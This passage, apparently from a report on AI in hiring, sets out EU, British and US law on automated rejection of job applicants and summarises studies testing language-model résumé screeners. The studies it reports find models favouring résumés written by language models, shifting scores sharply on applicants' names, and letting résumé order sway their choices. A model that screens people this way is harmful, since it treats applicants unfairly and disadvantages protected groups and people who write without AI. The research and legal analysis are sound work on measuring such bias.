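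The employer must give the applicant information about the decision and enable the applicant to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Equality Act 2010 also applies, whether a person or an AI system makes the decision.

British law is still strict about special categories of data. A significant decision based even partly on such data can't be solely automated unless the person has explicitly consented, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. The résumé line about cancer treatment is therefore as much of a problem in Britain as in the EU. For an employer that feeds whole résumés to a language model, this restriction may now be the main legal obstacle to rejecting people automatically.

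Maxwell, in *You're Hired*, dates the change to February 2026. According to the official note on the parallel rules for law enforcement, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), those rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and heavy reliance counts against an employer whose recruiter sees little except a score. Ministers can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

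For now, the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 gives the most detailed interpretation of the law. One part of it, *What is ADM?* (2026), tells organisations to consider the decision, its effect and the human involvement together. An employer that doesn't do this may look for human involvement at the wrong stage. For example, it might treat the job offer as the decision, which a panel of managers makes after interviews. But for an applicant whom the model rejected, the decision that matters was made at screening, and the panel never saw the application.

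According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, the ICO proposes a broad meaning of "decision", but the outcome must follow some consideration. Barnfield and Ruehr say that a yes-or-no eligibility criterion, for example, would not count. On that reading, the rules might not cover an automatic rejection for answering "no" to "Do you have a driving licence?", but they would cover a language model's judgement of whether a résumé shows enough backend experience.

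Human involvement is meaningful only if a person can exercise real influence over the decision before the employer applies it. According to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), that person also needs the authority, discretion and competence to change the decision. The ICO adds in its recruitment report that employers must involve people consistently for all candidates within a hiring stage. If a recruiter reads only the 50 applications just below the cut-off, some of those applicants may move forward, but the other rejections remain solely automated.

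The guidance isn't settled law. It was still a draft in the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026), and Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* expected the final version later that year, before a statutory code of practice. Ministers or a court could also take a different view of what counts as meaningful. It would still be unwise to rely on a much weaker standard, because the ICO objected to rubber-stamping years before the reform.

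### One click under both regimes

The employer with 1,000 applicants now lets the software mark everyone who scores below 60 for rejection. A recruiter sees a list of 600 names and scores and approves it in one click without opening any files.

| Question | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | Yes, and the score may itself be one | Yes |
| Is it solely automated? | Almost certainly, since the recruiter checked nothing | Almost certainly, since her involvement wasn't meaningful |
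| Is the effect significant? | Yes | Yes |
| May the employer do it? | Only under an exception, and 1,000 applications make necessity hard to argue | Yes with a lawful basis, unless the decision rests partly on special categories of data |
| What does it owe the applicants? | Advance information, human intervention, a chance to give their view and contest the decision | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest it |

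In the EU, the employer has probably broken the law 600 times. Better emails and an appeals process wouldn't make this lawful, because no exception applied. From December 2027, the employer would probably also breach the AI Act if the recruiter is its only overseer and has neither the training nor the time to question a score.

In Britain, the same rejections may be lawful in themselves, but the employer probably broke the law by providing no safeguards. It provided none because it believed the recruiter had made the decisions. If it accepts that they are automated, it can tell applicants so and give them a way to reach someone who can reverse the result. It would also have to deal with health and other sensitive details in the résumés. If the risk to applicants is likely to be high, it would have to carry out a data protection impact assessment as well, which is a written analysis of the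 risks and how it will reduce them.

The employer could instead have the recruiter read all 600 applications before anyone is rejected, which would take 20 hours at two minutes each. If she can change any result and actually considers each application, the rejections would not be solely automated under either regime. The AI Act's duties would still apply in the EU from December 2027, because they cover screening tools that assist a person as well as those that replace one.

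## What United States law requires

In the United States, the employer that rejected 600 people with one click would not have broken any general federal rule, because no such rule requires a person to review a hiring decision. Federal law instead asks whether the employer discriminated, however it reached the decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers disability. An employer can break all three laws even if recruiters read every application, and it can comply with all three even if nobody reads any. (Credit-reporting law may matter too, which is the theory behind a newer lawsuit, Kistler v. Eightfold.)

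Several states and New York City have added rules specifically for hiring software. Most require notice or testing, and few require a person to make the decision.

### Intent and effect

American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as writing "prefer men" into a screening prompt. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice excludes far more of one protected group than another and the employer can't justify the practice, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. For example, a rule against employment gaps of more than six months may exclude more women than men.

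EEOC v. iTutorGroup, a well-known American case of automatic rejection, was about disparate treatment. iTutorGroup hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The EEOC said that more than 200 qualified applicants were rejected, and that one of them got an interview after reapplying with a later date of birth. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000 and denied wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the allegations. The alleged rule compared dates of birth with an age cutoff and involved no generative AI, although commentators often call this the first AI hiring case.

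A language model is more likely to cause harm by marking applicants down for something more common in one group, such as a career break or a degree from a historically Black college, than by following an openly discriminatory prompt, which few employers will write. Applicants who suspect this will usually have to argue disparate impact, a theory the federal government has stopped enforcing.

The Supreme Court accepted the theory in 1971, in Griggs v. Duke Power. The company required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither was significantly related to performance in those jobs, and both excluded disproportionately many Black workers. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a claim now has three steps. Suppose a screener shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women:

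1. The rejected women must show that this particular screener caused the difference.
2. The employer must then show that the screener is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the women can still win by showing that it refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An untested language model seems hardest to defend at the second step. Federal guidelines from 1978 call for an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact to validate it, usually with evidence that the results are related to job performance.

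The third step could also be difficult for employers that use language models. Replacing a written exam takes months, but an employer can run the same 1,000 applications through a different prompt in an afternoon. If the second prompt selected equally qualified applicants and narrowed the gap between groups, the employer would have trouble justifying the first.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejected much of disparate impact liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the disparate impact theory. A rejected applicant could therefore no longer expect the EEOC to investigate a screener only because of its effects.

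On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, then set out the government's legal argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. It concluded that the EEOC's 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the candidates who passed.

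The memo keeps disparate impact theory as a way to detect hidden intent but limits it in three respects. First, an employer need only show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose, and selection procedures count as job-related unless they are arbitrary. Second, applicants must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity. Third, they must prove that an alternative would work equally well, including on cost.

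These changes could decide a case about screening by a language model. A model that compares résumés with a job description has at least a plausible connection to the job, so under the memo's reading it would probably pass the second step without a validation study. However, the memo never discusses AI. Its examples of presumptively job-related procedures include aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores, whose content an employer can inspect. A court might be less willing to presume that a score is job-related if nobody at the company can explain it.

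The Office of Legal Counsel's concern about cost is reasonable, because the guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the kind of validation study, and a firm with 40 employees is unlikely to produce them. The Office's reading of Griggs is harder to accept. The lower courts in that case had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court still ruled against Duke Power, saying that Congress was concerned with consequences as well as motives. The Office responds in its memo that there was a serious risk of intent, because the company had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may explain why the justices were suspicious, but they did not make it part of the rule they announced. The Office has better support in Louisiana v. Callais, a 2026 voting rights case in which the Supreme Court limited liability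 for discriminatory results in much the way the Office proposes for employment.

The memo is not a reliable defence for employers. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that represents employers, notes that it binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private lawsuits and claims under state law remain possible. The memo also sets aside age discrimination in a footnote, because age does not receive the same constitutional scrutiny as race. A company that stopped checking its screener because of the memo could therefore still face a lawsuit from rejected applicants over 40.

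Some states have instead strengthened their law on disparate impact. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on it in December 2025, and New York wrote the theory into its human rights law the same month. Illinois and California apply it directly to automated hiring. An employer that recruits nationally will usually have applicants in at least one of these states.

Because of the memo, an employer that measures its screener's results by race and finds a gap may worry that any correction will count as race-based. Title VII already forbids using different cut-offs for different races, and Ricci shows the danger of discarding results after people have competed. But an employer can test a screener before using it and then remove an irrelevant criterion for everyone. The Supreme Court said in Ricci that employers may consider how to design a fair test before they give it. Not testing seems riskier,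 because the employer then learns about the gap only when applicants sue and their expert witness presents it.

### Mobley v. Workday

No court has yet decided whether a widely used AI screener has an unlawful disparate impact. Mobley v. Workday, in federal court in northern California, has come closest. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with depression and anxiety, filed the case in February 2023 for himself and others in his position. He sued Workday rather than the employers that had turned him down. Workday supplies the software they used to receive and screen applications.

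Mobley alleged that the software had screened him out of more than 100 jobs for which he was qualified, because of his race, age and disability. Workday answered that it only provided software. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 because it didn't adequately support any theory that would make Workday liable, but she let him amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The EEOC, still under the Biden administration, then filed a brief supporting Mobley.

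In July 2024, Lin rejected the plaintiff's argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. But she allowed the disparate impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that an agent can itself be liable as an employer if employers have delegated to it a task they traditionally did themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

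Much of Lin's reasoning depended on how the software allegedly worked. In passages quoted by Epstein Becker Green, she noted the allegation that Workday's tools did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way", because they recommended some candidates and rejected others. A vendor would have a better defence than Workday if its filter only removed people without a driving licence, and a worse one if it sold language-model screeners, because those are meant to exercise judgement. Lin also refused to treat software differently from a human recruiter, warning that such a distinction "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", as quoted in Workforce Bulletin.

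Mobley had no access to Workday's system, so he relied on what he could see from outside. Some rejections had arrived within an hour of his application, and some outside business hours. Lin thought that the timing, the number of rejections and the allegation that Workday had trained its AI on biased data made it plausible that the software was rejecting him automatically for something other than his qualifications. An employer that sends rejections at 2 a.m. is therefore giving applicants evidence that nobody read their applications. (Delaying the email until morning would hide this, but it wouldn't make the decision any better.)

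On a motion to dismiss, the judge asks whether there would be a valid claim if everything in the complaint were true, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The judge therefore did not find that any of the allegations were true.

The case grew considerably on 16 May 2025, when Lin gave preliminary certification to a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Certification allows the plaintiff's lawyers to notify people in a similar position, who can then choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) held that applicants could sue together even though Workday's customers use its recommendations in different ways. The applicants shared the question of whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40, and all of them had "allegedly" competed "on unequal footing". Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes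 that the standard for certification at this stage is low. Workday can ask the court to break up the collective once both sides have exchanged evidence.

In July 2025, Judge Lin extended the collective to people whom Workday's HiredScore features had scored, ranked or screened. Workday objected that it had acquired HiredScore later and that the product used different algorithms, but she deferred those arguments to the later stage. Workday had to identify the customers that used these features, so an employer can become involved in the case without being a defendant. In December 2025, the court approved a plan for notifying applicants.

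Workday next argued that the ADEA doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Lin rejected this in March 2026. According to HR Dive, Workday had relied partly on Congress's failed attempts to amend the law to cover applicants, and Lin replied that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. But the federal appeals courts that cover Illinois and Florida have held that only existing employees can bring such claims under the ADEA. An older applicant's rights may therefore depend on which court hears the case, and a higher court could still end the central claim against Workday.

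By then three more plaintiffs had joined. On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled on which of their claims could stay in the latest complaint. The summary by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describes four results:

- The claims under California's employment discrimination law survived, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its Californian headquarters. It doesn't matter that an applicant lives in another state.
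- Jill Hughes's disability claim survived. She alleges that screening tools can use signs of illness, such as medical leave, as a proxy for disability.
- FaithLinh Rowe's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans failed, because she had not asked for permission to add it.
- Lin struck out a new theory about how Workday hires its own staff for the same reason.

Under a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, an employer's agent is liable for its own part in discrimination, even if the employer is not. A vendor in California that screens applicants for an employer could therefore face claims under California law over a Texan's application for a job in Texas.

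The June ruling concerned which claims could remain in the complaint. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* overstated it by reporting it as the go-ahead for a class action. The 2025 certification was preliminary and covered only age. In early July 2026, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that Lin had refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ADEA ruling. At that point, no court had found that Workday's tools discriminate against anyone.

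A Workday spokesperson told ITPro that the claims are false, that the company's tools "don't make hiring decisions", and that its customers keep full control of hiring. Workday also says that the tools assess only job qualifications and that it tests them rigorously for harm to protected groups.

Workday's argument about control resembles SCHUFA's claim that it only supplied scores and the banks decided. It may well succeed for customers whose recruiters read every application. For a customer that automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off, it would mostly shift the blame from Workday to the employer. The argument about qualifications is weaker, because disparate impact law covers neutral criteria that exclude one group more than another. Good test results would be a much better defense, if Workday produces them and they withstand questioning by the plaintiffs' experts.

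### What states and cities add

Some state and city rules apply to any use of AI in hiring, some only when the software strongly influences the decision, and some only when no person is involved.

| Rule | Trigger | Main demands | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | A tool that substantially assists or replaces discretionary decisions | Yearly independent bias audit, published summary, advance notice | No |
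| Illinois, HB 3773 | Use of AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and similar decisions | No discriminatory effect, notice | No |
| California, civil rights regulations | An automated system that makes or helps to make an employment decision | No discrimination, four years of records | No |
| California, privacy regulations | Software that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out with exceptions | No, but human involvement avoids these duties |
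| California, 2026 law on dismissals | A decision to fire someone | No decision by AI alone | Yes, for firing |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Automated technology that materially influences an important decision | Notice, explanation, correction of data | Not beforehand, but a person may have to review it afterwards |

New York City was early to require bias audits of hiring tools, and its experience shows that an audit requirement achieves little without enforcement. Since July 2023, an employer there may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using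 the tool.

The law doesn't set a ratio that a tool must reach. An employer could publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although the published figures might help someone sue under Title VII. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so a tool could do well in every audit and still discriminate by age or disability, as Mobley alleges. The city's rules also define "substantially assist" narrowly. The tool's output must be the only criterion, count for more than any other, or override conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition, and one that believes its recruiters make the decisions will conclude that it needs no audit. That belief may be unreliable, given that the British employers misjudged their own tools.

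The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right place. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how many employers comply, partly because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

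Since January 2026, Illinois's HB 3773 has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring and other employment decisions. It also forbids them to use ZIP codes as a proxy for such groups. The law's definition of AI includes generative AI. Employers must tell people that they use AI for these decisions, but the law doesn't require an audit or human review. Because the law covers discriminatory effects, the Office of Legal Counsel's memo gives employers in Illinois little protection.

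California has two sets of regulations that employers can easily confuse. The civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated systems, including those that only help a person decide. They don't require bias testing, but a court may consider whether the employer tested, how well, and what it did about the results. An employer that doesn't test therefore gives up a useful defence.

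The privacy regulations resemble the European approach more closely. From January 2027, they apply to larger businesses that use technology to make significant decisions, such as hiring, without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The recruiter who approved 600 rejections in one click would fail this test, as she would in Britain.

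In California, an employer that leaves the decision to software must tell applicants beforehand and, if they ask, explain how it used the technology in their case. It must also let them opt out, unless an exception applies. One exception covers employers that let applicants appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. Another covers software used only to assess whether someone can do the job, provided that it works for this purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Under this second exception, an employer can reject applicants automatically without offering an opt-out or an appeal. An employer that has never tested its screener would find it hard to show that it works.

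In September 2026, California went further for employees and banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. The ban doesn't cover applicants whom software rejects at screening. The difference makes some sense, because a fired employee loses an existing income, and employers fire far fewer people than they reject, so reviewing dismissals takes less work.

Colorado passed what would have been the broadest state law in 2024, but it never took effect. The Colorado AI Act would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess the impact of their systems, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed it to June 2026 and then replaced it with SB 26-189, a narrower act that starts in January 2027. The replacement drops the general duty of care and concentrates on telling people about automated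 decisions, explaining unfavourable ones, and giving people a chance to correct their data and ask for human review. (The trade press has assigned SB 26-189 to Connecticut, but putting the year before the bill number is Colorado's practice.)

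## Testing whether the model picks the better-qualified applicant

An employer that relies on California's exception for software that works, or that has to defend a screener in court as "job related", needs evidence that the screener can tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones. This evidence is hard to get because employers rarely know which of two applicants was better. They could compare the model's choices with their recruiters' choices, but recruiters make mistakes too, and a model that copied those mistakes would score well.

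Castleman and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the applicants. In their pairs of unequal résumés, one applicant has every qualification the other has plus another that the job asks for, so there is a right answer.

### Pairs with a known answer

The team collected 186 real job descriptions, mostly for technology and sales jobs, from Greenhouse, a company whose software employers use to post vacancies. A language model sorted each description into required and preferred qualifications and wrote a base résumé that met exactly the requirements. It then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three requirements at random, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the résumés, in case a screening model favoured its own writing. The team checked 80 pairs of résumés by hand and removed four with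 minor errors.

If R(a) is the set of applicant a's job-relevant qualifications, then a is better qualified than b when R(a) contains all of R(b) and at least one more qualification. If R(a) = R(b), they are equally qualified, whatever their names or hobbies. With this definition, nobody has to weigh one qualification against another. It also leaves out the comparisons that recruiters find difficult, such as an applicant who knows SQL but has never written automated tests against one who has written tests but doesn't know SQL.

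The model may pick either applicant or decline to choose. Castleman and colleagues count two things:

Criterion validity = (unequal pairs in which the model picks the better-qualified applicant) ÷ (all unequal pairs)

Discriminant validity = (equal pairs in which the model declines to choose) ÷ (all equal pairs)

The two measures need to be read together. Choosing by coin toss would give a criterion validity of 50% and a discriminant validity of zero, while a model that always declined to choose would get zero and 100%. The test used 2,361 unequal pairs and 4,448 equal ones. Each equal pair consisted of reworded copies of the same résumé with different names, or with awards and memberships that indicated race and sex.

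### How nine models did

The first column of results shows criterion validity when the applicants differed by one qualification, and the second shows it when they differed by three. The lower figure in each range is for résumés that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote, and the higher figure is for those that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. The last column shows discriminant validity for software engineering jobs.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart | Declines between equals |
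|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

The best models almost always picked the better applicant when the difference was three qualifications. When the difference was only one, even Claude Sonnet 4 failed to do so in 7% to 13% of pairs. Small differences probably matter more, since a popular vacancy is likely to attract many applicants who are nearly alike.

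Llama 3.3 70B did no better than a coin toss on those pairs, but 94% of its errors came from declining to choose. Declining also accounted for most errors by every other model except Llama 3.1 8B, which usually picked the weaker applicant when it erred. Castleman and colleagues would rather have a model err by declining, because a person can then look at both files. In a fully automated process no one does, so the software has to break the tie. If it does so at random, half of these undecided pairs go to the weaker applicant.

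Some of the errors are debatable. In one pair, the stronger applicant's summary included a sentence about "technical curiosity and passion", which six of the nine models ignored, as a sensible recruiter might have. In another, one applicant listed a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models treated them as equal. But the job asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", so the models may have been right if the second résumé showed that experience. The scores therefore probably understate the models' judgement a little.

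Other checks suggest that the scores are too high. Criterion validity was 6 points lower on average for nurse practitioners than for software engineers. It was 9 points lower when the team started from real résumés that software engineers had posted on Reddit for advice, rather than invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 92% on the real résumés, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 72% to 43%.

Rewording the prompt made little difference on average but had a large effect on Gemma 3 12B. When a person rephrased the prompt, the model's criterion validity fell from 96% to 69%, and the share of equally qualified pairs in which it declined to choose rose from 37% to 89%. The new wording apparently made it much more cautious.

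All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Larger and newer models did better in this test, so today's models are probably better still, though any particular one may not be. Castleman and colleagues designed the method to work with any job description, so an employer can rerun the test on its own vacancies with the model it intends to use.

### What a yes-or-no answer misses

Many screeners judge one résumé at a time instead of comparing two. Roy and colleagues compared six forms of answer, from a plain yes or no to a ranking of four applicants, using résumés built in much the same way. They used 210 résumés, 15 for each of 14 jobs in India, in fields from IT to medicine and law. For each job, a baseline résumé met the requirements, seven versions lacked one to three of them, and seven added one to three preferred qualifications.

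The next table shows in how many of the 14 jobs the model's average answer got worse after the team removed requirements.

| Model | Yes or no, one removed | Yes or no, three removed | 0–100 score, one removed | 0–100 score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

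In 12 of the 14 jobs, lacking three required qualifications did not make an applicant less likely to get a "yes" from Nemotron-3-Ultra, but it lowered the score the model gave the applicant in all 14.

A yes-or-no answer changes only when the model's judgement crosses whatever threshold it applies. MiniMax-M3 gave the backend engineer who lacked three requirements a lower score, but one still well above its threshold, so it answered "yes" every time. In effect, the model treated qualifications the employer had called required as desirable. A score at least lets the employer see the drop in the model's rating and decide what to do about it.

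Scores can also move in the right direction by too little to matter. The team estimated how much each missing qualification changed the score. A backend engineer without SQL lost about 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B and about 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An applicant without automated testing, which the job also required, gained about 2 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model, the three requirements had significantly different effects on the score. An employer that considers all three essential is therefore using weights it didn't choose and probably doesn't know about.

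A rubric could help because the model only has to mark each qualification as present or absent, and ordinary code can apply the rule, but the result still depends on how accurately the model marks them. The models seem to be better at identifying qualifications that are on a résumé than at detecting missing ones. All four reliably identified preferred qualifications that the team had added, but when three required ones were missing, the detection rate ranged from 26% (MiniMax-M3) to 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro).

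Human specialists didn't always agree with the intended order either. When the team showed them a baseline résumé beside an edited one, with the edit highlighted, they agreed in about 80% of 186 judgments. A model that misses some of these edits may therefore be ignoring differences that a specialist would also ignore. This doesn't justify Nemotron-3-Ultra's yes-or-no answers, though, because three missing requirements are hard to dismiss as a matter of opinion.

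### The order of the résumés

Comparing applicants directly should be easier than scoring them, since the model has both files in front of it. However, the result depended heavily on which file came first. Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger applicant 58% more often when that applicant's résumé came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. When the stronger résumé came first, both models picked it less than half the time. (The models could also declare a tie, so the weaker applicant didn't necessarily win the rest.)

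Rankings of four applicants showed the same pattern. Roy and colleagues tried all 24 possible orders of the résumés. The strongest applicant was most likely to be ranked first when their résumé was listed last, and less likely the closer it was to the beginning.

Castleman and colleagues shuffled the order of their pairs, which spreads an order effect evenly over the results but doesn't remove it. An employer that compares each pair only once is exposed to the full effect. If its software always puts earlier applications first, an early applicant could lose to a weaker one who applied later. An easy precaution is to run every comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the winner changes. For large pools, scoring each résumé separately is probably simpler.

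Order effects also make it harder to build a ranking from pairs. Castleman and colleagues point out that a model that judges every pair correctly can sort a pool of any size. But a model that is right 90% of the time may prefer Ann to Bob, Bob to Carla and Carla to Ann, and then who comes first depends on the software's sorting method.

### Why a cut-off has to be set again for each model

In Roy and colleagues' tests, the score cut-off that best matched each model's yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two models. An applicant with 60 points would therefore pass with the first two models and fail with the other two.

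Even the best cut-off didn't always reproduce the model's "yes" and "no" answers. The team measured the match by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of "yes" answers and the share of "no" answers that the cut-off gets right. Guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy was 98.7% for Nemotron-3-Ultra but only 78.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro often gave a résumé a score that didn't fit its own answer.

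A close match doesn't mean the cut-off is good. Nemotron-3-Ultra had the closest match, but its yes-or-no answers were the ones that barely reacted to missing requirements, so a cut-off of 56 would copy that fault. The employer would do better to set the cut-off using résumés whose qualifications it knows. For each job, it could score several résumés that meet every requirement and several that lack one, and look for a number that separates the two groups. If the groups overlap, no cut-off will work for that job, and the employer needs a different prompt or model.

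Scores can also change sharply when only the applicant's name changes. Roy and colleagues gave the same résumés different Indian names, some with surnames common among the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, and some with other surnames. They found no statistically significant link between the type of surname and the scores or shortlisting, but some individual gaps were very large. GPT-OSS-120B gave the IT résumé with two qualifications missing 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname belongs to the protected group, and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a surgeon's résumé 30 under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. For a senior lawyer, Nemotron-3-Ultra scored the protected-group surname higher, giving 78 to Sneha Yadav and 55 to Sneha Jha.

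The team picked out these cases afterwards, so they don't show a bias against lower castes. They suggest that a score can be unstable enough for a surname to change the outcome in either direction. That is little comfort to Pooja Nadar, who would miss a cut-off of 73 that Pooja Duraisamy would clear. (Whether names shift scores systematically is a question for matched-application audits.)

### A vendor's test of its own product

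Invented résumés are tidier than real ones, but a vendor with years of hiring records can test models on actual applicants. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) did this for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*. They compared Eightfold's product, Match Score, with nine general-purpose models on about 10,000 real applicant-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. Match Score was trained on earlier hiring data, while the other models received only a prompt, the job description and the résumé with personal details removed.

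The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. Match Score reached 0.85, and the best general models reached 0.77. Match Score also did better on impact ratios. Its lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.957, compared with 0.809 for the best general model, DeepSeek R1. For combinations of race and sex, its lowest ratio was 0.906, compared with 0.773 for the best general model, so every general model fell below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold.

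All four authors work for Eightfold, and the result serves the company's commercial interest. That alone doesn't make it wrong, and a model trained on hiring decisions plausibly predicts them better than one that wasn't. But the test favours Match Score in a way that has little to do with merit. It counts applicants as "successful" if they got as far as an on-site interview, an offer or a job, so a high AUC means agreement with past recruiters. If some of those recruiters had seen the Match Score when they decided whom to interview, which seems possible in Eightfold's own records, the product would partly be predicting the effects of its own earlier scores.

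Match Score's advantage also shrinks when scores are turned into decisions to select or reject. Anzenberg and colleagues report F1, a measure that combines the share of selected applicants who were successful with the share of successful applicants who were selected. Match Score had an F1 of 0.753 and GPT-4.1 had 0.749, which is practically the same. The cut-off for selection was each model's median score, and because many applicants tied at the median, GPT-4o selected about 68% of them. A real screener might pass only 10% or 20%, and both the accuracy and the impact ratios could be different at that cut-off.

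The comparison is still a reason to test a general model before using it. Cost doesn't justify skipping the test, since running 1,000 pairs of résumé and job cost Eightfold between about $1 and $21, depending on the model.

### Résumés that the screening model wrote

A screening model may also favour résumés written by a language model. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Language models wrote a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of its contents. Each model was then asked to choose the stronger of two summaries, its own and the human one.

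Bias here is the share of pairs in which the model picks its own summary minus the share in which it picks the human-written one. A model's summary might be better written, so the team adjusted for features such as length, vocabulary and tone. After adjustment, the bias was between 67% and 82% for the five larger models. GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100. Smaller models were much less biased, and the smallest showed no bias.

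Statistical adjustment can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so Xu and colleagues also asked people to compare summaries. Three models picked their own version even where the human judges preferred the original. This is better evidence of bias than the statistical adjustment provides, but in an earlier version of the paper the team acknowledges that it rests on only 30 pairs of résumés.

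"Self-preference" may not be quite the right name for this effect. It was far weaker when both summaries were written by models, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's writing to its own. Part of the effect may therefore be a preference for the polished style that many language models share, but in either case an applicant who writes without AI is at a disadvantage.

To estimate how this affects a shortlist, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations, with five human-written résumés and five rewritten by the screening model competing for four interviews. They report that applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in sales and accounting. The real advantage may be larger, because the chart in the paper's earlier version labels the figure as the AI percentage minus the human percentage. If these are shares of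 the interview places, a gap of 60 points means AI-written résumés got 80% of the places, four times the 20% that went to human-written ones.

The paired comparisons, though, gave the models only two short summaries and no job description. Style had more influence there than it would in full applications, where one applicant may have a required licence that the other lacks. The models were also from around 2024. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size in a real screener is unknown.

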